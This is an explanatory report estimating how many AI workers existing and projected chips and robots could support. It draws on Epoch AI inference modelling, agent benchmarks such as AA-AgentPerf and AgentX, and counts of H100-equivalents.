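# Chips and robots as limits on the number of AI workers

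## What are AI workers, and why would their number depend on hardware?

The human workforce grows by only around one percent in a normal year, and each new worker takes most of two decades to raise and train. AI systems that could do people's work would run on machines made in factories, which can increase their output much faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and computing, treats this contrast as the core of the case for explosive economic growth, because chipmakers can double the number of AI chips in a year and nobody can do that with the human population. If AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce could grow about as fast as the hardware, and an economy short of labour could grow many times faster than it does now. Formal growth models predict this faster economic growth only under certain conditions. The number of AI workers depends on how many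 chips and robots exist and how much work each can do.

The number of AI workers depends on hardware because every running copy of a model needs chips to do its arithmetic. A trained model is a file containing billions of numbers called parameters. Training produces these parameters, and running the model afterward is called inference. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but the model does work only when someone runs it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and for every token the chips must do roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is a FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of them done each second. Epoch guesses that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, uses 50 to 300 billion parameters at a time, and so needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. A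 thousand copies writing at once need chips to do about a thousand times as much arithmetic as one copy.

Physical work, such as picking fruit or fixing a pipe, requires a machine on site as well as computing. The robot chassis is the physical part of that machine, including its motors, joints, sensors and battery. The software that directs it can be copied as easily as any other file, but a factory has to build each chassis.

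### Workers, agents and chips

In this report, an AI worker is a running AI system, or a share of one, that does as much work as a person does in an eight-hour day. Because the unit measures output, a fast system may count as several AI workers and a slow one as a fraction of one.

A concurrent agent is one AI session running at a given moment. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) count these agents and convert them into full-time workers using only hours worked. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them, so one agent running nonstop covers the hours of 4.2 employees. Epoch's estimate of 33 to 171 million concurrent agents, for the most capable models on chips shipped through 2027, therefore becomes about 140 to 700 million full-time workers in their article.

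Speed can open a much wider gap between the two counts. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about how AI might develop, projects that a leading company will be running about a million copies of a superintelligent system at the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Those copies would do the thinking of 50 million people during the working day, and of 210 million if they also ran through nights and weekends. But thinking 50 times faster does not mean producing 50 times as much, because a worker still has to wait for an experiment to finish or a customer to reply.

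There is also no agreed way to convert tokens into human work. Epoch's first method starts from the speed of human thought, which it puts at about 380 words a minute. That comes to some 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens, over eight hours, so an AI worker is defined as anything that processes that many tokens a day. But a token from a model may accomplish less than a token of human thought. Epoch's second method uses software tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had timed human programmers on. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, which is equivalent to 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. The second estimate is therefore about 3 to 33 times the first.

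The chips are accelerators, also called AI chips, which are processors built for the simple, repetitive arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. Accelerators vary so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. The total computing power it shipped doubled, because the mix had shifted toward more powerful chips.

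Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. (8-bit numbers are short, low-precision numbers that AI companies now use widely for inference.) The H100 is the unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch acknowledges that this is an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which affect how many sessions a chip can serve.

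### Chips in existence and chips made each year

The number of AI workers at any moment depends on the stock of hardware, meaning everything installed and still running. Production, the amount factories add in a year, limits how fast the stock can change. Some counts of the stock instead include every chip sold. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were in operation. The figures differ because Epoch assumes that a chip takes three months to get from sale to use.

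Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The number of chips is growing more slowly. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, forecasts that shipments of high-end accelerators will rise 64.5% in 2027 to 25.95 million, according to the news report *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU* (聯合新聞網).

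Mixing up the two units can produce odd results. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that data centres held about 20 million AI chips and were on course to hold about 200 million by the end of 2028. If these are physical chips, the projection is hard to reconcile with DIGITIMES's forecast. Adding the rest of 2026's shipments, the 26 million forecast for 2027 and 2028 shipments another 65% higher to the existing 20 million gives a total of roughly 100 million. The comparison is loose because the forecast covers only high-end chips, but a doubling every nine months looks far more like a trend in computing power than in the number of chips.

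When chip production grows 2.5-fold each year, the last two years account for about 84% of all chips ever made, so failures among older chips have little effect on estimates of the current stock. Epoch ignores retirements in its database for roughly this reason.

The stock of chips keeps multiplying only while production keeps rising. Suppose output had grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and then levelled off. Factories would still be making chips at a record rate, but the stock would grow by 60% in the first flat year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third, and by then worn-out chips would start to slow growth further. For the AI workforce to double every year, chip factories would therefore have to keep expanding at something like the pace of the recent boom.

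### Two sums

A short multiplication connects hardware to labour:

**AI workers = chips in existence × share free for inference × workers per chip**

Chips here can mean physical chips or H100-equivalents, as long as the last factor uses the same unit. The middle factor is needed because AI companies also need chips to train new models and run experiments.

Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the autumn of 2025 and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, for inference. Its central estimate was that this inference hardware could support 7 million digital workers, so each H100-equivalent could do the work of about 15 people. The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 workers to around 300 million. With 480,000 H100-equivalents, that is a range from less than one worker per chip to more than 600. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about how much human work a chip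 can do, because Epoch was fairly sure how many chips OpenAI had (between 800,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents).

The number of AI workers depends on computing capacity multiplied by the number of agents each unit of computing power can serve, so it can grow faster than computing capacity alone. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over one year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. This implies that the number of agents each unit of computing power could serve rose about 1.8-fold. These figures estimate what the hardware could do and don't measure completed work.

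The robot version has two factors:

**Physical workers replaced = robots in service × human-equivalent days of work per robot**

The second factor is how many eight-hour days of human labour one robot does per working day. A robot that ran for sixteen hours at half a person's pace would do one day's labour. If it ran for eight hours at a quarter of a person's pace, it would do 0.25, and replacing a million people would take four million robots. Charging and repairs lower the figure further.

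This factor has much less room to rise for robots than for chips. One accelerator can serve many sessions at once, and better software can raise that number, but a robot can do only one job in one place at a time. At human pace, a robot that never stopped would replace 4.2 full-time workers (168 hours a week divided by 40). To replace more, it would have to work faster than a person or do the job in a better way. Robots also need computing to direct them, on board or in a data centre, so a large robot workforce would add to the demand for chips.

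### How many people there are to compare with

The counts mean little unless they are compared with the number of people who work now. The table's American figures for population and knowledge workers are the ones Li and Bye use, and the knowledge-worker figure comes from the consulting firm Deloitte. The world figures are round numbers.

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| US population | 342 million |
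| US full-time workers, 2024 | 135 million |
| US knowledge workers | 100 million |
| US workers outside knowledge work | 35–60 million |
| World workforce | 3.5 billion |
| World, mainly manual workers | 1.5–2.5 billion |

The figures in the two rows for manual and other non-knowledge work are the least reliable. For the United States, subtracting 100 million knowledge workers from 135 million full-time workers leaves 35 million, while subtracting them from all workers, about 160 million including part-timers, leaves 60 million. The remainder includes shop assistants as well as builders. The world range is a guess. Farming and industry each employ about a quarter of the world's workers, and a good deal of service work, such as cleaning, cooking and driving, is also physical. Many jobs combine knowledge work and physical work. A nurse spends part of a shift on records and decisions, which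 an AI worker could in principle take over without a body, and part of it lifting and washing patients.

OpenAI's notional 7 million workers of 2025 are few compared with these figures. Epoch describes the world's working population as two orders of magnitude larger, but the ratio is nearer 500 to 1. This also limits how far the growth argument applies today. Doubling 7 million AI workers adds only 0.2% to a workforce of 3.5 billion, even if each is a perfect substitute for a person. Total labour starts to grow as fast as the hardware only when AI workers are about as numerous as people, which takes nine doublings from 7 million.

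### Capacity is not ability

All these estimates assume AI that can do the work, and current systems can do only some of it. Epoch says its figure of 7 million does not mean OpenAI could take over 7 million people's jobs, because current AI cannot do many tasks however much computing power it gets. The figure is the amount of work the hardware could support on tasks the models can do. Likewise, an estimate of hundreds of millions of agents on the chips of 2027 describes how many the hardware could run, and the number of jobs replaced could be a small fraction of that.

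Because jobs are bundles of tasks, it is hard to tell from outside whether AI that takes over some tasks has replaced a worker. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports on a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, run with the polling firm Ipsos, in which one in five said that AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. By the respondents' own account, AI has replaced people at those tasks, but the survey does not show how many of the coworkers and contractors lost a job and how many did something else with the time.

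As AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, a count of AI workers becomes a better guide to its economic effect. Epoch argues that the count could then understate that effect, because AI will also do things that no person can. Li and Bye think it is an open question whether demand will grow fast enough to use all the agents that the chips could run, or whether the companies building this capacity will end up with too much of it.

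## How many AI workers can one chip run?

Epoch AI's central estimate works out at about 15 AI workers per H100-equivalent, with a range from less than one to more than 600. That range has to be narrowed to estimate how many chips a large AI workforce would need. Researchers have tried comparing a chip's computing power with the brain's, counting the tokens that go into a day's work, and modelling or measuring how many sessions a chip can serve at once.

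### Comparing a chip with a brain

The brain comparison divides a chip's speed by the speed a computer would need to do what a human brain does. A widely used estimate of the speed needed comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a million billion operations a second, is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software.

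Carlsmith's main estimate comes from counting the signals in the brain. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its neurons, and each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith checked this range by taking artificial systems that imitate a known part of the brain, such as the retina, and scaling up their arithmetic to the size of the whole brain. He also used physics to estimate an upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and thermodynamics limits how much information anything can erase with that much power, so he thought it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

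An H100's peak 8-bit speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is twice Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. Chips rarely get near their peak when they run language models. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's inference chips achieve 5% to 30% of it, based partly on estimates for two open models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. At those rates, an H100 is equivalent to 0.1 to 0.6 of a brain. A chip can run for 24 hours a day while a person works for eight, so one H100 could run 0.3 to 1.8 AI workers. Using 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain instead widens the range to between 0.003 and 180 workers.

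Epoch also did this division for all of OpenAI's inference hardware in the autumn of 2025 and got about 100,000 workers. Epoch says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is about 70 times smaller.

The brain figure is an unreliable guide because Carlsmith estimated the hardware that would be enough for a program nobody has written, while AI workers run on existing programs that work differently. At Epoch's guess of 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, GPT-5 would need roughly 1 to 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s to write at the speed of human thought, a little over eight tokens a second. That is 200 to 1,200 times less than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Part of the gap may exist because the brain also handles things other than the thinking an employer pays for, such as vision and balance. A model's token may also achieve less than a token's worth of human thought.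 The comparison also counts only arithmetic, but a chip writing text is usually limited by how fast it can fetch data from memory.

In a pessimistic case, AI that could replace people would need as much arithmetic as a brain does, and an H100-class chip would run about one worker.

### Counting the tokens in a day's work

The token comparison requires knowing how many tokens a chip produces in a day and how many tokens make up a day's human work.

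Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. It divided the computing power of OpenAI's inference chips by the computation GPT-5 needs per token, which gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. It also estimated output from usage, which gave about 20 trillion, assuming that ChatGPT sends 4 billion messages a day averaging 4,000 tokens each and that outside software using OpenAI's models adds another 25%. Epoch's median estimate was 19 trillion, which is about 40 million tokens a day, or 460 a second, for each of 480,000 H100-equivalents.

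The estimate depends heavily on how many tokens a day equal one person's work. At Epoch's figure of 240,000, which is based on human thinking speed, one H100-equivalent does the work of 165 people. At the 800,000 to 8 million that METR's software tasks imply, it does the work of 5 to 50.

The two rates differ because a language model does nearly all its work in words. It writes out its reasoning, tries a fix, gets an error message and writes out more reasoning. A programmer can recognise a familiar bug, or skim a file and see that it doesn't matter, with hardly any words.

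A model can also need fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. Epoch notes that GPT-5 needs far fewer for translation. If a translator finishes 3,000 words in a day, that day equals 240,000 tokens at the thinking-speed rate, but a model could write the same 3,000 words in about 4,000 tokens.

METR's tasks are also an imperfect measure, because they cover only software. Multiplying the tokens for an hour-long task by eight probably overstates the tokens in a real working day, since few people work eight hours without a break. But the tasks give a token count per finished task, which is what an employer would care about. So 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day is the better rate for converting a chip's output into a number of workers, at least for jobs that resemble programming.

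### How a chip serves many sessions at once

Following a request through the hardware helps explain why one chip can do the work of many people and what stops it from doing more, which neither comparison explains. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) does this for a particular model on particular machines.

The model is Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly. It scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. It has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 500 gigabytes (GB). The machines are Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, each of which links 72 Blackwell GPUs closely enough to share one copy of a model. A GB200 rack can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ 4-bit operations a second. It has 13.4 terabytes (TB) of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked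 memory beside each processor, and can read 576 TB a second from it.

When a request arrives, the model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill. The rack therefore fetches the parameters from memory once and uses them on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed of this stage. For each token, the model also calculates numbers called keys and values, which it uses to relate later tokens to that one. The rack stores these in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. For Kimi K2.6 the cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for a prompt of 8,000 tokens.

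Then the model writes its answer, a stage called decoding. It can produce only one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the rack has to fetch the parameters again, along with the session's whole KV cache. With a single user, fetching the 32 billion parameters in use (16 GB) takes about 28 microseconds and the arithmetic on them takes about 0.09 microseconds, so the processors are idle more than 99% of the time.

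Batching fixes much of this. The rack handles many users' requests together, so each fetch of the parameters produces a token for every user in the batch. But a bigger batch takes longer to get through each step, so each user gets tokens more slowly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers semiconductors and AI, runs a public benchmark of inference hardware called InferenceX. In one configuration in its *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. The number of AI workers per chip therefore depends on how fast each has to work.

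Each session needs its own KV cache, which batching can't share, so long sessions strain memory. At 128,000 tokens, a Kimi K2.6 session has a cache of about 4.5 GB. Each GPU in a GB200 rack has about 186 GB of HBM, and its share of the model takes up 7 GB, so it has room for about 40 such sessions, or 20 at the model's limit of 256,000 tokens. The rack must also read each cache in full for every token it writes in that session. An agent waiting for a test to finish still takes up HBM unless the operator moves its cache to the server's ordinary memory and loads it back later.

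### Epoch's model of a rack

Epoch turned this account into a calculation. A rack can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so Epoch takes the time for each stage to be whichever of the two is longer:

**stage time = max(arithmetic time, data-moving time)**

The arithmetic for each token is:

**FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters + 2 × (dₖ + dᵥ) × context length × heads × layers**

The active-parameter term counts one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use. The rest of the arithmetic is for attention, the step in which the model uses earlier tokens to process the current one. The lengths of the key and value vectors are dₖ and dᵥ. The model repeats this step in every attention head of every layer. Since it uses all the earlier tokens to process each token in a prompt, the attention arithmetic for the whole prompt grows with the square of its length.

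The data to move consists of the parameters and the KV caches:

**cache size = numbers stored per token and layer × layers × bytes per number × context length × users**

Epoch's main example is an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer on a GB200 rack. B is the number of users in the batch, and times are in milliseconds.

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
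| Writing 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

Most of these entries are easy to check. The parameter arithmetic for one prompt is 64 billion FLOP times 8,000 tokens, which takes the rack 0.7 milliseconds, and attention accounts for the rest of the first entry. The 868 comes from fetching 500 GB a thousand times at 576 TB a second. (A large batch uses all of the model's experts between its users, so the rack has to fetch the whole trillion parameters.)

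Reading prompts leaves the memory links idle, and writing answers leaves the processors idle. Operators exploit this by reading the next batch's prompts while the current batch writes, a technique called chunked prefill. The time for a full cycle is then the larger of the two column totals:

**cycle time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds**

**output tokens per second = 1,000 × B ÷ cycle time in seconds**

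The two expressions in the bracket are equal when B is 869. With fewer users than that, moving data takes longer than arithmetic, and each extra user raises the rack's total output because the time spent fetching the parameters is shared among more users. With more than 869, arithmetic takes longer, so the total stays at about 670,000 tokens a second and extra users only slow each other down. Small changes in the inputs can move this crossover substantially. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch gives 0.3 milliseconds instead of 0.5 for the arithmetic of writing, which would raise the crossover to about 1,090 users. Longer prompts lower it much more, to 130 users at 25,000 tokens, because attention arithmetic grows so quickly with prompt length.

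Epoch also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses in a single pass. This roughly triples the speed of generating tokens when memory is the limit, and raises overall throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2. With everything included, Epoch calculates a theoretical 610,000 output tokens a second for the rack in one part of its article and 640,000 in another.

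Real racks do worse than this, so Epoch calibrated the model against 111 InferenceX runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. In the best fit, the hardware achieved 65% of its peak arithmetic speed and 30% of its peak memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds for each token. Those values cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack to 400,000 tokens a second.

That reduction looks small given that the uncalibrated model overestimated the measured runs fivefold on average. Epoch explains that the error was smaller in runs with high throughput. Arithmetic is the limit at large batch sizes, so the mild 65% penalty on arithmetic matters most and the harsher 30% penalty on memory matters little. But Epoch acknowledges that even the largest runs in the data used systems much smaller than a full rack, so its figure for short prompts is an extrapolation.

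### From tokens to workers

Chipmakers had sold about 1.9 million GB200 GPUs and 1.5 million GB300 GPUs by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that if these 3.4 million GPUs all ran Kimi K2.6, they could write 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 and 500 million with prompts of 128,000. The number of workers one GPU can run is the number of tokens it can write in a day divided by the number one worker writes in a day.

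| Prompt length | Output tokens per GPU per second | Output tokens per GPU per day | Workers per GPU at 8 million tokens a day | Workers per GPU at 0.8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 508 million | 64 | 635 |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 152 million | 19 | 191 |
| 128,000 | 147 | 12.7 million | 1.6 | 16 |

So the same GPU might support fewer than two AI workers or more than six hundred. Context length accounts for a factor of 40 in this range, and the conversion from tokens to work accounts for a factor of 10. At the thinking-speed rate of 240,000 tokens a day, the GPU would support 53 workers with the longest prompts and about 2,100 with the shortest.

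Typical use gives some idea of which row matters. Epoch cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in which the average request has about 6,000 input tokens. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000, and long sessions easily reach several hundred thousand. An AI worker that could take over a person's job would presumably have to keep track of a lot of material, so the lower rows are probably more relevant.

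The table also rests on several assumptions, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- Every GPU runs at full load day and night, and none of them trains models. Real demand has peaks and troughs, so this makes the figures too high.
- The model is about the size of Kimi K2.6. Moonshot charges 7.5 times less per output token than OpenAI does for GPT-5.5, and Epoch infers that Kimi is significantly smaller. A chip would run fewer workers based on a larger model, unless that model needed fewer tokens for the same job.
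- Kimi K2.6 needs as many tokens for a day's work as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, and all of them are output. Epoch priced the METR tokens as output, but a count that included text the model had read would make the figures too low.
- Each user gets at least 35 tokens a second. A company that didn't mind slower workers could run more of them.

Data from companies that use AI heavily offer a loose check on the token rate. Epoch calculates that Meta's 85,000 employees each used about a million output tokens per day in one month, which is within the METR range. However, those employees were using AI to help with their jobs rather than to do their jobs entirely.

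The bottom row's most serious flaw is its assumption that every request is new. In Epoch's long-context case, the rack processes 128,000 tokens from scratch for every 1,000 it generates. But an agent sends nearly the same prompt at every step, with a little added at the end, and a well-run system keeps the cache from the previous step. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that systems running recorded agent sessions can take more than 95% of the prompt from the cache.

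If the whole prompt is already cached, the main limit becomes the time needed to read the caches from HBM. A GB200 rack can read a 4.5 GB cache in about 8 microseconds at its peak speed. With Epoch's fitted values for memory speed and delay, a rack could run roughly 790 sessions of 128,000 tokens at 35 tokens a second each. Each GPU would then handle 11 sessions and produce about 385 output tokens a second, compared with 147 in Epoch's estimate. This raises the number of workers per GPU from 1.6–16 to about 4–42. Speculative decoding would raise it further, and the small uncached part of each prompt would lower it.

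### What happens on real hardware

One InferenceX result directly tests the top row. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T*, a GB300 rack processed 10,203 tokens a second per GPU with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, while each user received 63 tokens a second. The total appears to include the prompts. If so, only a ninth of it, about 1,130 tokens a second, is output. The listing also shows about 1,200 users at once, which is consistent with this reading for a rack of 72 GPUs. Epoch's model gives about 5,900 output tokens a second for the average Blackwell GPU, five times as much. Some of the gap comes from speed, since a rack could serve more users at once if each received 35 tokens a second. Even so, the measured result suggests that 64 to 635 workers per GPU is too high.

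The links between chips also matter. The B300, which usually comes in servers of eight, is a close relative of the GPU in the GB300. On the same kind of request, at 40 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis measured only 2,181 tokens a second per B300 and 867 per H200. The H200 is the last and best version of the generation before Blackwell.

Fixed requests of this kind are still a poor approximation of an agent's work. In June 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-AgentPerf, a direct test of how many agents a system can run at once. According to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the firm recorded coding agents as they fixed problems in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 turns. It then replays the recordings on a system and adds agents until the system can no longer meet a speed target. Prompts range from about 5,000 to 131,000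 tokens and average 27,000. The simulated agent pauses after each tool call, typically for about a second.

Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open model, supported 57.5 concurrent agents per GPU at the slowest of the test's speed targets, compared with 1.4 for an H200. Nvidia puts that target at 30 tokens a second, while Artificial Analysis's launch page puts it at 20. An agent writing 30 tokens a second without a break would produce 2.6 million a day, as much as 0.3 to 3.2 workers, so the 57.5 agents on one GPU would equal 19 to 186 workers.

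| Test | Chip | Result per chip | Workers per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5–K2.7, 8,000-token prompts | GB300 | 1,130 output tokens a second | 12–122 |
| Kimi K2.5–K2.7, 8,000-token prompts | B300 | 240 output tokens a second | 3–26 |
| Kimi K2.5–K2.7, 8,000-token prompts | H200 | 96 output tokens a second | 1–10 |
| AA-AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 57.5 agents | 19–186 |
| AA-AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro | H200 | 1.4 agents | 0.5–4.5 |

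The AA-AgentPerf result for the GB300 is almost the same as Epoch's 19 to 191 workers for prompts of 25,000 tokens. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the two differ in the model, the mix of chips and whether the system reuses its cache. Real agents also stop writing whenever they wait for a tool or for the rack to process input. On the other hand, three quarters of requests have to run faster than the target, so agents write more than 30 tokens a second between pauses. Counting hours alone, as Li and Bye do, would turn 57.5 agents into about 240 full-time workers.

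Later AA-AgentPerf results will be harder to use in this way. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now uses a system's total throughput, including cached prompt tokens, as the main result instead of the number of agents.

SemiAnalysis has its own agent test, AgentX, with much longer prompts. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, it replays 393 sessions that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, agreed to share, with synthetic text replacing the original text. The median request has 142,016 tokens of input and 444 of output. In 44% of the sessions, the main agent starts parallel helpers, called subagents. These put a particular load on the hardware because each starts with nothing in the cache, so the system has to read its whole prompt. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that bursts of subagents delay the first token of an answer.

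AgentX results show that counting output tokens can be a poor way to measure this kind of work. In SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, GB300 racks lead with 8,047 tokens a second per GPU at 50 tokens a second per user, as of August 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.6. If the median request were typical, only about 25 of the 8,047 tokens would be output, enough for 0.3 to 2.7 workers. That estimate is probably too low, because a few very long answers can pull the average well above the median, and an agent that reads 142,000 tokens to make a small, correct edit may have done a lot of work. Sessions per GPU would be a better measure, but SemiAnalysis lists the number of sessions (about 48 in a similar test at a higher speed) without the number of GPUs that served them.

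### Why the generation of chip matters so much

A GB300 GPU's peak 8-bit speed is about two and a half times that of an H200. But AA-AgentPerf shows it supporting 41 times as many agents, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T* shows it processing 169 times as many tokens at 107 tokens a second per user.

Memory explains a good part of this. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 1.4 TB, while a server with eight H200s has about 1.1 TB of HBM. The model doesn't fit, so the operator has to spread it over several servers with slower links between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does fit but leaves little room for KV caches.

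Software explains some of the remaining difference. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* points out that nobody has written the tuned code Kimi K3 would need to run well on H200-generation chips. In the first AA-AgentPerf results, Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that it might have more room to improve. The H200 figures therefore describe what owners of older chips get today when they run very large new models. Those owners would get better performance from a smaller model.

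Epoch AI tried to separate the hardware from the software in its Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026 as an alternative to comparing chips by FLOP/s. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip could handle at once, given its memory, its links to other chips and the number formats it supports. Each request has 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s. That is well above the ratio of their peak speeds and far below the gaps in the agent tests, as one would expect if uneven software accounts for much of those gaps. The index has a bias of its own, since a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted throughput when Epoch compared the index with real results for Kimi K3.

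The next generation may not bring as large a jump. According to the same report, Epoch expects Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200 to have about 2.2 times the agent capacity of a GB300. Nvidia claims up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt, but it measured that at 160 tokens a second per user on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and SemiAnalysis has not yet reviewed the result. A comparison at a single high speed can produce a very large ratio simply because the older chip is near its maximum speed.

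The H100-equivalent is a rough unit for counting workers because the gaps between chip generations are so large, but an average conversion is still possible. Epoch estimates that the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. That would be about 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or 2.4 per GPU. The 19 to 191 workers per GPU in the middle row of Epoch's model then become 8 to 80 per H100-equivalent, a range that includes the 15 from its earlier estimate for OpenAI.

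Three estimates seem most relevant to agents doing long pieces of office work on Blackwell GPUs: 4 to 42 workers per GPU with a long prompt in the cache, 19 to 191 from Epoch's middle case, and 19 to 186 from AA-AgentPerf. They overlap at around 20 to 40, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all three use the same token rate, taken from one model's performance on software tasks. The overlap still gives a usable round number of 30 AI workers per Blackwell GPU, or a little over 10 per H100-equivalent, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

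## How many chips would thousands, millions or billions of AI workers need?

At 30 AI workers per Blackwell GPU, a thousand workers need 33 GPUs, less than half of one 72-GPU rack. A million need 33,000 GPUs, or about 460 racks. A billion need 33 million GPUs, about ten times the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025.

The figure for a thousand workers assumes the model is small enough to fit on that many chips. One copy of Kimi K2.6 fills three GPUs, but a model with ten trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would fill 27 before there was room for a single session. A company running a model that large would need nearly as much hardware for ten workers as for a hundred.

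### How many chips exist

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents when Epoch released its chip sales database on 8 January 2026. Epoch has since put the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million. The two figures are consistent if the January release covered sales only up to September, because the stock was growing by about 25% every three months.

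Much of the total depends on Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from its AI revenue and GPU prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. Those 7 million GPUs are equivalent to about 11 million H100s. Chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei make up the remaining 4 or 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon. For most chips, its 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median.

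If the stock of AI chips has kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. If chips take three months to install, about 32 million of those would be running. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that growth has averaged 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That pace would put the total near 50 million, but the average includes the much faster growth of 2023.

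Most of these chips are in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the country received 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022, and China about 10%.

### Chips needed for each number of workers

The table compares the chips needed with a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents. In the brain row, an H100 equals 0.3 to 1.8 workers. The short-context row is based on SemiAnalysis's measurement for prompts of 8,000 tokens, because Epoch's calculated figure was about five times higher than the hardware achieved. The long-context rows are for prompts of 128,000 tokens. In these three rows, the range comes from counting a day's work as 0.8 million to 8 million tokens.

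| Assumption | H100-equivalents for 1,000 workers | For 1 million | For 1 billion | Share of stock for 1 million | Multiple of stock for 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much arithmetic as a brain | 560–3,300 | 560,000–3.3 million | 560 million–3.3 billion | 1.4–8% | 14–83 |
| Short context | 20–200 | 20,000–200,000 | 20–200 million | 0.05–0.5% | 0.5–5 |
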